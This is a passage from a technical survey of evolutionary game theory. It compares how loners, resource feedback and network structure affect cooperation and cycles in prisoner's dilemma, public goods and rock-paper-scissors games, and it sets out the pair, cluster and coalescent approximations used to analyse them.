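A loner is a player who declines to take part and receives a small, guaranteed income instead. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, Szabó and Hauert added loners to a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns b from a cooperator, and a player facing a defector earns nothing. If either player in a pair is a loner, both receive σ. In the main example, b is 1.5 and σ is 0.3, so staying out is worse than mutual cooperation but better than mutual defection.

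Each of the three strategies can then invade one of the others. The table gives total payoffs for players with four neighbours each.

| Invaders | Surrounded by | Payoff of each invader | Payoff of the players next to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One defector | cooperators | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| One loner | defectors | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Two adjacent cooperators | loners | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Defectors beat cooperators by exploiting them, but once no cooperators are left, defectors earn nothing from each other and loners do better. Cooperators can then safely start again among the loners, though it takes two neighbouring cooperators. A single cooperator has nobody to play with and earns 1.2, the same as the loners around it, so it may disappear or gain a cooperating neighbour by chance. Each member of a pair earns 0.7 more than a loner, so with K = 0.1 it copies a loner only about once in every 1,100 comparisons.

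This cyclic dominance does not produce a lasting cycle in a well-mixed population. Everyone meets loners equally often, so defectors always earn more than cooperators, by b − 1 times the share of cooperators in the population. The share of cooperators among the players who take part can therefore only fall. Cooperators earn more than loners while this share is above σ, or 30 percent, and defectors earn more than loners while it is above σ/b, or 20 percent. Below 20 percent, loners earn the most and take over, and the cycle cannot restart because the share of cooperators cannot recover.

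### The same game on three structures

Szabó and Hauert compared this result with simulations on a random regular graph and a square lattice. The payoffs and the noise K were the same throughout, and players on both networks followed the Fermi rule and had four neighbours.

| Who meets whom | Population | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, equally often | infinite (equations) | only loners |
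| Four random, fixed neighbours | 500,000 players | all three strategies, in a limit cycle |
| Four nearest neighbours on a lattice | 600 × 600 players | all three strategies, at constant frequencies |

This comparison isolates the effect of space unusually well. A few fixed partners are enough for cooperators to survive, but the frequencies stop oscillating only if those partners are also close together in space. On the lattice, the oscillations of distant regions cancel out, as in rock-paper-scissors. Triangles of mutual neighbours, which complicated Segovia-Martin's comparison, cannot explain the difference here, because this lattice has none and the random graph has almost none. Both populations were also so large that random fluctuations were barely visible beside the oscillation.

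On the random graph, strategy frequencies oscillate only when the temptation b is high enough. Below b = 1.039, loners die out and cooperators coexist with defectors. Between 1.039 and 1.485, all three strategies survive at constant frequencies. The limit cycle begins with a Hopf bifurcation at 1.485, and the oscillations become larger and slower as b rises. Above about 1.82, they grow until strategies die out. On the square lattice, loners die out below b = 1.026, but Szabó and Hauert found no oscillation at higher temptations.

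If cooperators die out first, loners replace the defectors, and if loners die out first, defectors replace the cooperators. At b = 1.8, close to the upper threshold, about 87 percent of runs with a million players ended with only loners and 13 percent with only defectors.

Raising the temptation to defect, b, makes defectors less common and loners more common on both networks, as long as all three strategies coexist. A higher b helps defectors replace cooperators, which leaves more defectors for loners to replace. Rock-paper-scissors with unequal attack rates behaves the same way.

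Loners also raise the average income of the population on the lattice, even though their own income never changes. At a temptation of 1.5, defectors would take over if everyone had to play, and nobody would earn anything. With loners present, the average payoff on the lattice is higher than a loner's income, though still far below the total of 4 that each player would earn if everyone cooperated. Cooperators earn clearly more than defectors. Average payoffs are lower on the random graph, where cooperators form clusters less easily. In the well-mixed population, everyone ends up with exactly the loner's income.

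### Why the mixed population needs larger groups

Loners can produce a lasting oscillation in a well-mixed population too, but only if the game has more than two players. In a public goods game, each participant can contribute 1 to a common pool, which is multiplied by a factor r and shared equally among all participants. *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2001) adds loners to this game and analyses it with the replicator equation.

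If S players take part, a contributor gets back r/S of each unit it pays in. Suppose r is 3 and each game has five invited players. If all five take part, a contributor gets back 0.60 of each unit, so it would earn more by keeping the money. If three are loners and stay out, a contributor gets back 1.50. EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games* explains that cooperation becomes the better choice once the typical group is smaller than r. Cooperators therefore recover after loners shrink the groups.

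The turning point comes from averaging over the possible group sizes. If a share z of the population is loners, the number of participants among the other four invited players has a binomial distribution. For r = 3, contributing earns more than defecting on average when z exceeds about 46 percent. With a loner income of 1, the only equilibrium with all three strategies present has 46 percent loners and 27 percent each of cooperators and defectors.

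EvoLudo describes this equilibrium as a centre surrounded by closed orbits, like the one in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors. The centre exists only if r is greater than 2. At lower r, a population that leaves the all-loner state eventually returns to it.

The value of 2 comes from the smallest possible group. A lone participant has nobody to play with and receives the loner's income, so a game needs at least two players. If r is below 2, a contributor cannot recover the full payment even in a group of two, and defecting is always better. Group size also explains why the prisoner's dilemma with loners cannot oscillate in a mixed population. Every game has exactly two players, so loners cannot make the groups smaller.

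### Public goods on a lattice

In *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, Szabó and Hauert (2002) simulated the public goods game on square lattices with sides of 400 to 2,000 sites. Each player's score came from one group, made up of the player and its four nearest neighbours. The loner's income was 1. Players followed the Fermi rule with K = 0.1 and a small extra cost for changing strategy.

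When everyone had to take part, cooperators survived only if r was above 4.526. This threshold is slightly lower than in a well-mixed population, where defecting is the better choice as long as r is below the group size of 5. With loners, cooperators survived whenever r was above 2. All three strategies coexisted until r reached 4.6005, above which loners died out. Voluntary participation therefore preserves cooperation for r between 2 and 4.526, where clusters alone would fail. Between 4.526 and 4.6005, cooperators no longer need loners, but loners can still survive at the defectors' expense.

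The lower threshold happens to equal the one for the mixed population, but for a different reason. On the lattice, a cooperator in a group without defectors earns r − 1. If r is below 2, this is less than the loner's income of 1, and only loners survive. With a loner income of 0.5, the lattice threshold would fall to 1.5, whereas closed orbits in a mixed population would still require r above 2.

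Between the two lattice thresholds, the three strategies replace one another in waves that move across the lattice, while their overall frequencies fluctuate around steady values. Patches of each strategy grow as r falls toward 2. The correlation length is proportional to 1/(r − 2), so lowering r from 2.10 to 2.05 doubles it. As r nears 2, cooperators and loners also become equally common, and defectors survive only as small islands among the cooperators.

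If the lattice is too small, the few defectors can die out by chance. Cooperators then replace the loners, and the run ends in full cooperation, which is misleading. Szabó and Hauert avoided this by using very large lattices and preparing the starting states, either by lowering r gradually from a higher value or by placing strips of defectors and loners next to each other in a population of cooperators.

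The exact thresholds also depend on the rules. EvoLudo includes a version in which all sites update at once. In that version, at r = 3.7, loners vanish quickly, but the last defector typically takes another 20,000 to 30,000 generations to disappear. Someone who stopped the simulation after 5,000 generations would wrongly conclude that defectors survive.

### A resource that players deplete

A mixed population can cycle when loners add a third strategy to the dilemma, or when there are still only two strategies but a shared resource adds a second variable. *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) studies a population whose cooperators restore a resource and whose defectors deplete it. Defectors do better when the resource is plentiful, and cooperators do better when it is scarce.

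Let x be the share of cooperators and n the state of the resource, from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (full). With a full resource, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. With an exhausted resource, cooperators and defectors exchange payoffs, so a cooperator earns 5 from a cooperator and 1 from a defector, while a defector earns 3 and 0. In between, the payoffs are a weighted average. If cooperators restore the resource twice as fast as defectors deplete it, the equations are

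ε dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n)

dn/dt = n(1 − n)(3x − 1)

A smaller ε makes strategies change faster relative to the resource. Cooperators increase while the resource is less than half full, and the resource increases while more than a third of the population cooperates. Neither variable can settle unless a third of the population cooperates (x = 1/3) and the resource is half full (n = 1/2).

From any other starting point with both strategies present and a resource that is neither full nor exhausted, the population follows a closed orbit. The proof again depends on a conserved quantity, which for these payoffs is

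[x(1 − x)/(1 + x)²] × [n(1 − n)]^(1/ε)

The table follows one such orbit for ε = 1.

| Moment | Share of cooperators | State of the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators peak | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Resource peaks | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Cooperators bottom out | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Resource bottoms out | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The resource lags one stage behind the cooperators. It keeps recovering after cooperators begin to decline and keeps shrinking after they begin to recover. This delay makes the population overshoot the balance point every time.

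Closed orbits occur only if the payoffs satisfy an exact condition, such as the symmetry in this example. In general, let the subscript 0 mark payoffs with an exhausted resource and 1 payoffs with a full one. Weitz and colleagues proved that the balance point is unstable if

(P₁ − S₁)/(T₁ − R₁) > (S₀ − P₀)/(R₀ − T₀)

The population then approaches a heteroclinic cycle between nearly full cooperation and nearly full defection, while the resource alternates between nearly full and nearly exhausted. This is called an oscillating tragedy of the commons. If the inequality is reversed, the oscillations die out and the resource settles at an intermediate level.

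In one of their examples, the left side is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and the right side is 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17, so the swings grow. The right side is small because, when the resource is exhausted, a player facing a defector gains little by cooperating, earning 1 instead of 0.75. Raising the cooperator's payoff in this situation above 1.5 would reverse the inequality. Preventing the tragedy therefore depends most on rewarding people who cooperate when the resource is depleted and others around them still defect.

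### Local and shared resources

In *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons*, Lin and Weitz (2019) turned these equations into simulations of individual players, beginning with a mixed population of 10,000. A random player meets an opponent and, with a probability that depends on its payoff, produces an offspring that replaces a third player chosen at random.

The third player matters because if the offspring replaced the opponent, a meeting between two cooperators or two defectors could never change the frequencies, and the payoffs from those meetings would have no effect. Lin and Weitz showed that this version does not follow the replicator equation even in a large mixed population, whereas their three-player version does, apart from the usual chance effects in a finite population.

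They then moved the game to a 100 × 100 lattice, where players met and replaced only their nearest neighbours. Each site had its own resource, which could stay in place, diffuse slowly to neighbouring sites, or spread instantly across the whole lattice. An oscillating tragedy persisted only if the resource spread instantly. Overuse in one place then changes the payoffs everywhere at once, so distant regions go through the cycle together, much as they do with random links in rock-paper-scissors.

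In three simulations with the same payoffs, the patterns differed with how the resource spread. When the resource stayed in place, a circular wave of cooperators spread outwards, and defectors invaded the restored sites it left behind. When the resource diffused slowly, small groups of cooperators moved around and divided while defectors pursued them. When the whole lattice shared the resource, cooperators formed a single large cluster that expanded and shrank by increasing amounts until it died out.

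Lin and Weitz counted an oscillation as a tragedy only if the resource or the share of cooperators swung across more than 98 percent of its range, so their result rules out extreme swings for local resources but not smaller ones. They also used only one lattice size, which makes it harder to tell small regular oscillations from noise.

A lattice can help or harm the resource, depending on the game played when the resource is exhausted. When the payoffs formed a coordination game, in which cooperating is the better choice only if the opponent also cooperates, the lattice prevented the tragedy of the commons for some payoffs that would cause it in a well-mixed population. When they formed a snowdrift game, the lattice reduced the range of payoffs at which the resource survived. The lattice's effect differs between these two games in the same way when payoffs are fixed.

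Chen, Guan and Wu (2024), in *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback*, likewise found that clusters on a square lattice made a prisoner's dilemma with local resources more stable than in a well-mixed population. But local resources could stop the oscillation without a lattice if players' strategies affected the resource's renewal strongly enough.

### An environment for every pair

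Players on Lin and Weitz's lattice, unlike those in their mixed population, have only a few neighbours, and those neighbours are close together. Betz, Fu and Masuda (2026) separated these two differences by comparing four networks in *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*. One was a complete graph of 1,000 players, each linked to all the others. The other three had 10,000 players each: a random regular graph with ten neighbours per player, another with four, and a square lattice with four.

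In this model, every link between two players has its own environment, either rich or depleted. Defecting is the better choice in a rich environment, and cooperating is better in a depleted one. At each step, the program either gives one player a chance to copy a neighbour under the Fermi rule or updates the environments of all of one player's links. Links tend to become rich between cooperators and depleted between defectors. With the probabilities in the main simulations, if players never changed strategy, a link between two cooperators would be rich about 73 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for a link between a cooperator and a defector and 30 percent for a link between two defectors.

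In a large mixed population, the outcome depends on the share of steps that update environments and on the noise K. If environments change slowly compared with strategies, the equations predict a limit cycle. As environments change faster, the cycle disappears through a Hopf bifurcation and the frequencies settle. Less noise makes players respond more strongly to payoffs, so environments have to change faster to prevent oscillation.

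The table summarises simulations at three settings. Players' payoffs are averages over their neighbours.

| Environmental steps and noise | Complete graph | Ten random neighbours | Four neighbours, random or on a lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, K = 0.2 | all cooperate or all defect, depending on the start | cooperation rises from every start | intermediate cooperation from every start |
| 15%, K = 0.25 | sustained oscillation | swings die away | swings die away |
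| 5%, K = 0.2 | only one strategy left within one cycle | swings die away | swings die away, leaving about 57% cooperators |

In the first row, the complete graph ended in full defection if at most 20 percent of players cooperated at the start, and in full cooperation if at least 40 percent did. At 30 percent, either outcome was possible. On the sparser networks, cooperation could grow even if only 1 percent of players cooperated at the start, probably because cooperators formed clusters.

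For the last row, the equations predict a limit cycle that alternates between long periods of almost full cooperation and almost full defection. In all ten simulations on the complete graph, chance eliminated the rarer strategy during one of these periods, after at most one cycle. The cycle in the second row is narrower and stays further from extinction, and its simulations kept oscillating for as long as they ran. A predicted oscillation may therefore be real but too wide to last in a population of 1,000.

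The cycle also differs from the heteroclinic cycle that Weitz and colleagues found, even when it passes close to extinction. Links keep switching at random in both directions, so the environment never becomes completely rich or completely depleted, and the equations produce a limit cycle.

Szabó and Hauert's game with loners oscillated on a random graph with four neighbours per player but settled on the lattice. In the present model, the oscillations die away on both. Having only a few fixed partners is therefore enough to stop them here, even if those partners aren't near each other. A lattice result alone could not have shown whether the small number of fixed partners or their closeness was responsible.

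The evidence is weaker for the graph with ten neighbours. Betz and colleagues plotted the average of ten runs for each sparse network, which can hide a real oscillation. At the slowest environmental setting, an approximation based on pairs of neighbours predicts that the ten-neighbour graph keeps oscillating, so averaging may partly explain why the plotted swings fade. With four neighbours, the same approximation predicts that the swings die away, as they do in the plotted average.

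### Feedback without a delay

The oscillation depends on a delay in the environment's response. *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (Chen, Zhang and Li, 2026) removes this delay by letting the environment depend only on the current share of cooperators, x. The model then has a single variable, so a mixed population cannot cycle.

When everybody cooperates, the payoffs are R = 3, S = 1 and chosen values of T and P. When everybody defects, cooperators and defectors exchange payoffs, with weighted averages in between, as in the model by Weitz and colleagues. The replicator equation becomes

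dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)[(S − P) + x(R − T − S + P)]

The factor 2x − 1 changes sign at x = 1/2, where the two sets of payoffs have equal weight and both strategies earn the same. If the original game is a prisoner's dilemma, defectors earn more when x is above one half and cooperators earn more when it is below, so the population settles at one half. If it is a harmony game, in which cooperating is always the better choice, the advantages are reversed, and cooperation spreads only if more than half the population already cooperates.

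The lattice simulations used 100 × 100 sites, four neighbours and the Fermi rule with K = 0.01. The percentages in the table are shares of cooperators.

| T and P | Game when everybody cooperates | Mixed population | Square lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | harmony | 100% from starts above 50%, otherwise 0 | 100% from starts above 10% |
| 1 and 2 | coordination | 100% from starts above 50%, otherwise 33% | 100% |
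| 4 and 2 | prisoner's dilemma | 50% | about 35% |
| 3.5 and 0 | snowdrift | 67% from starts above 50%, otherwise 0 | about 20% from starts above 15%, otherwise about 4% |
| 4.5 and 0 | snowdrift | 50% from starts above 40%, otherwise 0 | about 15%, or about 2% from low starts |

The lattice makes the outcome depend much less on the starting share of cooperators, as in the simulations by Betz and colleagues. In the prisoner's dilemma, and in the snowdrift games that start with enough cooperators, the lattice has fewer cooperators than the mixed population. In the harmony and coordination games, it allows cooperation to spread from a much smaller starting share. Starting with the cooperators in one central block instead of scattering them at random changed the early patterns but not the final state.

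Chen and colleagues conclude that the lattice eliminates the state in which everyone defects, but this is too strong, because full defection remains an absorbing state under any copying rule. The low values in the snowdrift rows may even reflect runs that ended in full defection. Each curve is an average of 20 runs, so an average of 4 percent could mean that cooperators died out in 16 runs and settled near 20 percent in the other four. Separate curves for each run, or larger lattices, would show whether the snowdrift game has a second stable level of cooperation.

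## What the mathematical approximations predict

A grid has too many possible configurations for anyone to solve exact equations for all of them. Approximations instead follow small groups of neighbouring sites and estimate larger patterns from them. For some games, these approximations show why a grid changes the outcome, but equations for pairs of neighbours cannot explain why cycles level out.

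### From single players to pairs

In a network where every player has k neighbours and either cooperates or defects, let x be the share of cooperators. Let qC be the probability that a random neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates, and qD the probability that a random neighbour of a defector cooperates. In a large well-mixed population, qC and qD both equal x. If cooperators form clusters, qC is higher than x and qD is lower.

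Only two of these three numbers are independent. Counting the links between cooperators and defectors from either side must give the same result, so

x(1 − qC) = (1 − x)qD

Exact equations for pairs are difficult because they involve the frequencies of triples, whose equations involve still larger groups, and so on. When a defector becomes a cooperator, for example, the number of cooperating pairs rises by the number of its neighbours who cooperate, which depends on the whole neighbourhood.

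The pair approximation stops this sequence by assuming that a neighbour's strategy depends only on the player's own strategy. If one neighbour of a defector cooperates, each of the others still cooperates with probability qD. This is reasonable on a network without short loops, where two neighbours of a player have no short connection except through that player. It is less reasonable on a square lattice, where the neighbours above and to the right of a player share a second common neighbour at the diagonal site.

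### One extra cooperator

The equations become simple under weak selection, when payoffs only slightly affect copying. For the Fermi rule, this means a very high noise K. Copying is then almost random, so the share of cooperators, x, changes slowly, but every switch still rearranges pairs. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) use this difference in speed in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, letting qC settle while treating x as constant.

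We can find where qC settles by counting pairs of neighbouring cooperators. A defector that copies a cooperator forms one such pair with the neighbour it copied and, on average, (k − 1)qD more with its other neighbours. A cooperator that copies a defector breaks up (k − 1)qC pairs on average. With random copying, both kinds of switch are equally frequent, so gains and losses balance when

(k − 1)qC = 1 + (k − 1)qD

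Combining this with the count of links gives

qC = (k − 2)x/(k − 1) + 1/(k − 1)

With four neighbours, qC is (2x + 1)/3 and qD is 2x/3.

| Share of cooperators, x | Cooperator's neighbour cooperates, qC | Defector's neighbour cooperates, qD |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 40% | 7% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 90% | 93% | 60% |

Even when cooperators are very rare, a site next to one has a one in three chance of holding another, because copying creates cooperators next to existing ones.

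These values suit a random regular graph better than a square lattice. Szabó and Fáth note that purely random copying on a two-dimensional lattice makes patches keep growing, though only logarithmically with time. So qC never settles at the value in the table on an infinite square lattice.

### When benefits exceed k times the cost

Suppose a cooperator gives each neighbour a benefit b, at a cost c per neighbour. Under death-birth updating, when a player dies, its neighbours compete for the empty site. Now compare a cooperator and a defector that are both next to this site.

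Both interacted with the player who died, so any difference in the benefits they receive comes from their other k − 1 neighbours. By the balance above, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among them than the defector has. At x = 10 percent and k = 4, for instance, the averages are 1.2 and 0.2. The cooperator therefore receives b more than the defector but pays kc. It has the advantage if b is greater than kc, or

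b/c > k

With four neighbours, cooperation spreads only if the benefit is more than four times the cost, and with eight, only if it is more than eight times the cost.

The same argument shows why the copying rule matters. Under the Fermi rule, the cooperator and the defector being compared are neighbours. The cooperator again has one extra cooperator among its other neighbours, but the defector has the cooperator it is compared with as a neighbour. Both receive the same benefits on average, but cooperating lowers the cooperator's own payoff, so defectors win however large b is. This agrees with the simulations in which cooperators could not survive any temptation as K approached infinity. The clusters that survive at moderate K depend on stronger selection.

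If the player's own strategy competes with those of its neighbours, the threshold rises to k + 2. Ohtsuki and colleagues call this rule imitation, and Roca and colleagues used it as their version of death-birth updating. Defectors at the edge of a cluster earn more than the cooperators there, so they are less likely to switch strategies.

The derivation assumes weak selection, a network without short loops, the same number of neighbours, k, for every player, and a population much larger than k. Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule in populations of 100 and 500, on lattices and several kinds of random network. They started each run with one cooperator and used a million runs to estimate how often cooperators took over. The thresholds also held approximately on networks where players had different numbers of neighbours, with k taken as the average number.

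### A replicator equation for graphs

*The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) extended this method to any number of strategies. Under weak selection, the frequencies still follow a replicator equation, but each payoff aᵢⱼ becomes aᵢⱼ + mᵢⱼ, where the correction mᵢⱼ depends on the copying rule.

| Rule | Correction mᵢⱼ |
|---|---|
| Fermi or birth-death | (aᵢᵢ − aⱼⱼ + aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ)/(k − 2) |
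| Death-birth | [(k + 1)(aᵢᵢ − aⱼⱼ) + aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)] |
| Imitation | [(k + 3)(aᵢᵢ − aⱼⱼ) + 3(aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ)]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)] |

Under birth-death updating, a player reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. The formulas require at least three neighbours per player.

The correction is antisymmetric (mᵢⱼ = −mⱼᵢ). Strategy j loses whatever strategy i gains in their local competition, so the population's average payoff does not change. As k grows, the correction shrinks towards zero, leaving the ordinary replicator equation.

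The correction to the payoffs can turn one game into another. In one of Ohtsuki and Nowak's examples, a prisoner's dilemma has R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1. With three neighbours and death-birth updating, the correction is 2, so S rises to 2 and T falls to 6. These are the payoffs of a snowdrift game, and the population settles at 50 percent cooperators. Under the same conditions, a prisoner's dilemma with R = 15, S = 0, T = 16 and P = 8 becomes a stag hunt, in which cooperators take over if they start above 5/7 of the population (about 71 percent).

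The copying rule can also reverse the effect of a graph. The next table applies the equation to the stag hunt from the section on coordination games, with R = 1, S = −0.65, T = 0.65 and P = 0. It gives the share of the population that cooperators must exceed to take over.

| Neighbours per player | Mixed population | Death-birth | Fermi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65% | 28% | 80% |
| 8 | 65% | 51% | 70% |

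*Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) gives a test for which strategy is more common in the long run under death-birth updating, when rare mutations keep reintroducing both. Cooperation is more common if σR + S > T + σP, where σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1) and k is the number of neighbours. In a large well-mixed population, σ is 1. A higher σ gives more weight to what players earn against others using the same strategy. In this stag hunt, cooperation passes the test with four neighbours but narrowly fails with eight, which matches the thresholds of 28 and 51 percent.

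For the snowdrift game under the Fermi rule, the equation gives the earlier weak-selection formula. It predicts that a graph starts to lower cooperation at a cost-to-benefit ratio r of 0.5 and that, with eight neighbours, cooperators die out at 0.875. Both values are higher than in the lattice simulations, but the simulations are not a strict test because they used strong selection and players never copied a neighbour who earned less. For death-birth updating and imitation, the equation predicts more cooperation than in a mixed population at every r.

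*Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* extends the approach to games with more than two players. Its equation compares the average payoff of a strategy's users with that of their neighbours.

### Why the correction does not damp rock-paper-scissors

Suppose again that a win in rock-paper-scissors pays a, a loss pays −b and a tie pays nothing, where b no longer stands for the benefit of cooperation. For a strategy and the one it beats, the ties cancel in the correction. Under the Fermi rule, this leaves

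m = (a + b)/(k − 2)

The payoff is then a + m for a win and −b − m for a loss. These still sum to a − b, and the sign of this sum determines whether the population spirals towards the centre or away from it. The other rules give smaller values of m, which cancel in the same way. The graph therefore cannot change the stability of the centre if all three wins have the same payoff and all three losses have the same payoff.

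In the zero-sum game, the population follows the same closed orbits as before but at a different speed. Ohtsuki and Nowak state this result for zero-sum games in general. With wins of 0.55, losses of 1 and four neighbours, m is 0.775, so the corrected payoffs are 1.325 and −1.775. The population still spirals outwards, but each period near a single strategy lasts about 1.3 times as long as the one before, compared with 1.8 times in a well-mixed population.

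Ohtsuki and Nowak's own rock-paper-scissors example seems to contradict this. In a well-mixed population the strategy frequencies spiral outwards, while on a graph with three neighbours per individual they spiral inwards under death-birth and imitation updating, but not under birth-death updating. But the three strategies earn different payoffs against their own kind (0, 4 and 2).

The unequal ties cause the change. Subtracting 4 from every payoff in the second column and 2 from every payoff in the third makes all the ties zero without affecting the well-mixed population. The corrected payoffs then make the centre unstable under all three rules. The example therefore does not show that graphs generally damp cyclic dominance.

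Weak-selection theory thus does not predict that the cycles of simple rock-paper-scissors will level out on a grid. It also leaves out the mechanism seen in simulations, because its equations contain only one set of frequencies for the whole population. They cannot represent one region that is mostly rock while a distant one is mostly paper.

### Pair equations under strong selection

Researchers can also use the pair approximation when selection is strong, but they usually have to solve the equations numerically. Under the Fermi rule, whether a player copies a neighbour depends on both players and all their other neighbours, which makes eight sites if each player has four neighbours. The approximation estimates the probability of each arrangement of strategies on these sites from the probabilities of its pairs.

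The equations include the number of neighbours but not how the links are arranged, so they give the same prediction for a square lattice and a random regular graph with four neighbours. Szabó and Hauert compared this prediction with simulations of the prisoner's dilemma with loners. The table gives the values of the temptation b at which the outcome changes.

| Change as b rises | Pair approximation | Random regular graph | Square lattice |
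|---|---|---|---|
| Loners begin to survive | 1.049 | 1.039 | 1.026 |
| Oscillation begins | 1.467 | 1.485 | not found |
| Swings grow until strategies die out | about 1.85 | about 1.82 | not found |

On the random graph, the approximation also closely matches the average frequencies and the size of the oscillation. It should suit this kind of network, because the average loop gets longer as the population grows. On the square lattice, it predicts oscillations that do not occur. It also fails to reproduce how loners disappear there as the temptation falls. Their share follows the law of directed percolation on the lattice, but falls linearly to zero in the equations and on the random graph.

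Betz and colleagues found that pair equations for their game with environmental feedback generally matched simulations on sparse networks more closely than the well-mixed equations did.

The approximation does much worse for the basic lattice model of rock-paper-scissors. When the three strategies are equally common, it predicts a 5/9 chance, or 56 percent, that a player has the same strategy as a random neighbour. The weak-selection formula gives the same value for x = 1/3 and k = 4, but simulations on the square lattice give 74 percent. The predicted correlation length is 0.91 sites, compared with a measured 2.8.

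The pair equations also predict the wrong motion. They make the centre unstable, so the frequencies spiral outwards in ever longer cycles. This spiral is further from the lattice's behaviour than the mixed population's closed orbits are, even though the pair equations contain more information about neighbours.

The prediction does fit random regular graphs with six neighbours. It does not fit the limit cycles on graphs with three or four neighbours, although short loops are rare there too. Szabó and Fáth suggest that random fluctuations stop the swings from growing, and that these fluctuations matter more when players have fewer neighbours. Averages over pairs are apparently too coarse to include this effect.

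### Following four or six sites at once

A natural next step is to follow larger clusters of sites, as Szabó and colleagues did for rock-paper-scissors on the square lattice with temporary random links. Their four-site equations track the probability of every pattern on a 2 × 2 block. With three strategies, there are 3⁴ = 81 patterns, compared with nine for a pair.

When a site changes strategy, it affects all four of the 2 × 2 blocks that contain it. These blocks cover a 3 × 3 square, so the equations need the probability of each nine-site pattern. Szabó and colleagues estimate it as follows:

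1. Multiply the probabilities of the four overlapping 2 × 2 blocks.
2. Divide by the probabilities of the four pairs that neighbouring blocks share, since the product counts each of them twice.
3. Multiply by the probability of the central site's strategy, to correct for dividing it out too often.

The six-site equations describe the probabilities of 3 × 2 blocks, which have 729 possible patterns. They estimate the probability of a 3 × 3 square by multiplying the probabilities of the two blocks that cover it, then dividing by the probability of the middle row, where the blocks overlap.

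A 2 × 2 block is the shortest loop on a square lattice, so equations for such blocks can include both routes by which a strategy can reach a diagonal site. Pair equations treat these routes as unrelated. Including the link between them is enough to make the centre stable when all links are local. The block equations also reproduce the limit cycle at moderate levels of random contact and the growing swings at higher levels.

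| Share of random contacts at which | Pairs | Four sites | Six sites | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oscillation begins | none needed | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| swings grow until one strategy is left | none needed | 9.7% | 10.9% | 17.0% |

The larger clusters predict the right sequence of outcomes, but the thresholds they give are still well below the simulated ones. Going from four sites to six improves only the upper threshold, and only slightly. The next square block, with 3 × 3 sites, would have 19,683 patterns.

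Larger clusters improve the approximation more on a random regular graph with three neighbours per site. Szolnoki and Szabó replaced some contacts with temporary random ones and measured the share of temporary contacts at which the limit cycle gives way to growing oscillations. This share was 7.9 percent in simulations, 6.7 percent in the six-site equations and 1.9 percent in the four-site equations. In a later review, Szabó and Fáth instead report growing spirals for the four-site equations even without temporary contacts. In both accounts, the six-site equations produce a limit cycle close to the simulated one.

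### Many small mixed populations

Another approach ignores the arrangement of individual sites but allows different regions to be at different stages of the cycle. Szöllősi and Derényi (2007), in *Evolutionary games on minimally structured populations*, divide a population into many groups of N individuals, each well mixed. When an individual dies, its replacement is either the offspring of another member of the group or a migrant from the whole population. The parameter μ sets how common migration is.

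Within each group, the frequencies tend to follow the replicator equation. Chance makes the groups diverge, more so when N is small, while migration moves each group towards the population average. The groups go through the cycle together if migration dominates, but if chance dominates, they are at different stages of the cycle and their average stays steady.

Szöllősi and Derényi reproduced both lasting coexistence and global oscillation in this way, so neither result requires a detailed lattice. The theory still required computation, because they found the full equation hard to solve and instead simulated 10,000 to 100,000 groups with random fluctuations.

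### Tracing strategies backwards

Coalescent theory gives exact results for weak selection on finite networks, with no assumption about loops. It starts from purely random copying and traces each player's strategy back through the chain of players it was copied from. If we go back far enough, any two players' strategies come from a common source. The coalescence time is the average time back to that source. When it is short, the two players are likely to have the same strategy.

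Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, describe the calculation in three steps:

1. For the chosen copying rule, find the condition under which a small effect of payoffs helps cooperation.
2. Insert the payoffs of the game, which shows which coalescence times the condition requires.
3. Solve the equations for these times on the chosen network.

For the game with benefit b and cost c, a lattice makes this easy because all its sites are equivalent. Start at a random player and take one, two or three random steps from neighbour to neighbour. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average coalescence times for the players at the start and end of these walks. Under death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation if

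b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂

Two players who compete for an empty site are two steps apart. A cooperator receives benefits from players one step away, while its competitor receives them from players three steps from the cooperator. The condition therefore compares how closely related a player is to its own neighbours and to its competitor's neighbours.

In suitable units of time, t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N + N/k − 3, where N is now the size of the whole population. The exact condition is

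b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

On a square lattice with four neighbours, the threshold is about 4.26 for 100 players and 4.002 for 10,000. The pair approximation's threshold of k is therefore correct for large lattices, even though they have loops. Triangles also make no difference, because the calculation uses only the chance that a random walk returns to its start after two steps, which is always 1/k. In public goods games, more distant players also affect payoffs, and Wang and colleagues report that the exact thresholds depend on the number of triangles, which the pair approximation leaves out.

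Networks without such symmetry require much more computation. For N players, the equations for the coalescence times involve an N² × N² matrix. With 1,000 players, that is a million rows and a million columns, although most entries are zero on a sparse network. According to Wang and colleagues, a laptop does not have enough memory for populations of about this size, and the largest published calculation has around 5,000 players. The same laptop can easily simulate a 400 × 400 lattice with 160,000 players.

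### Takeover and coexistence

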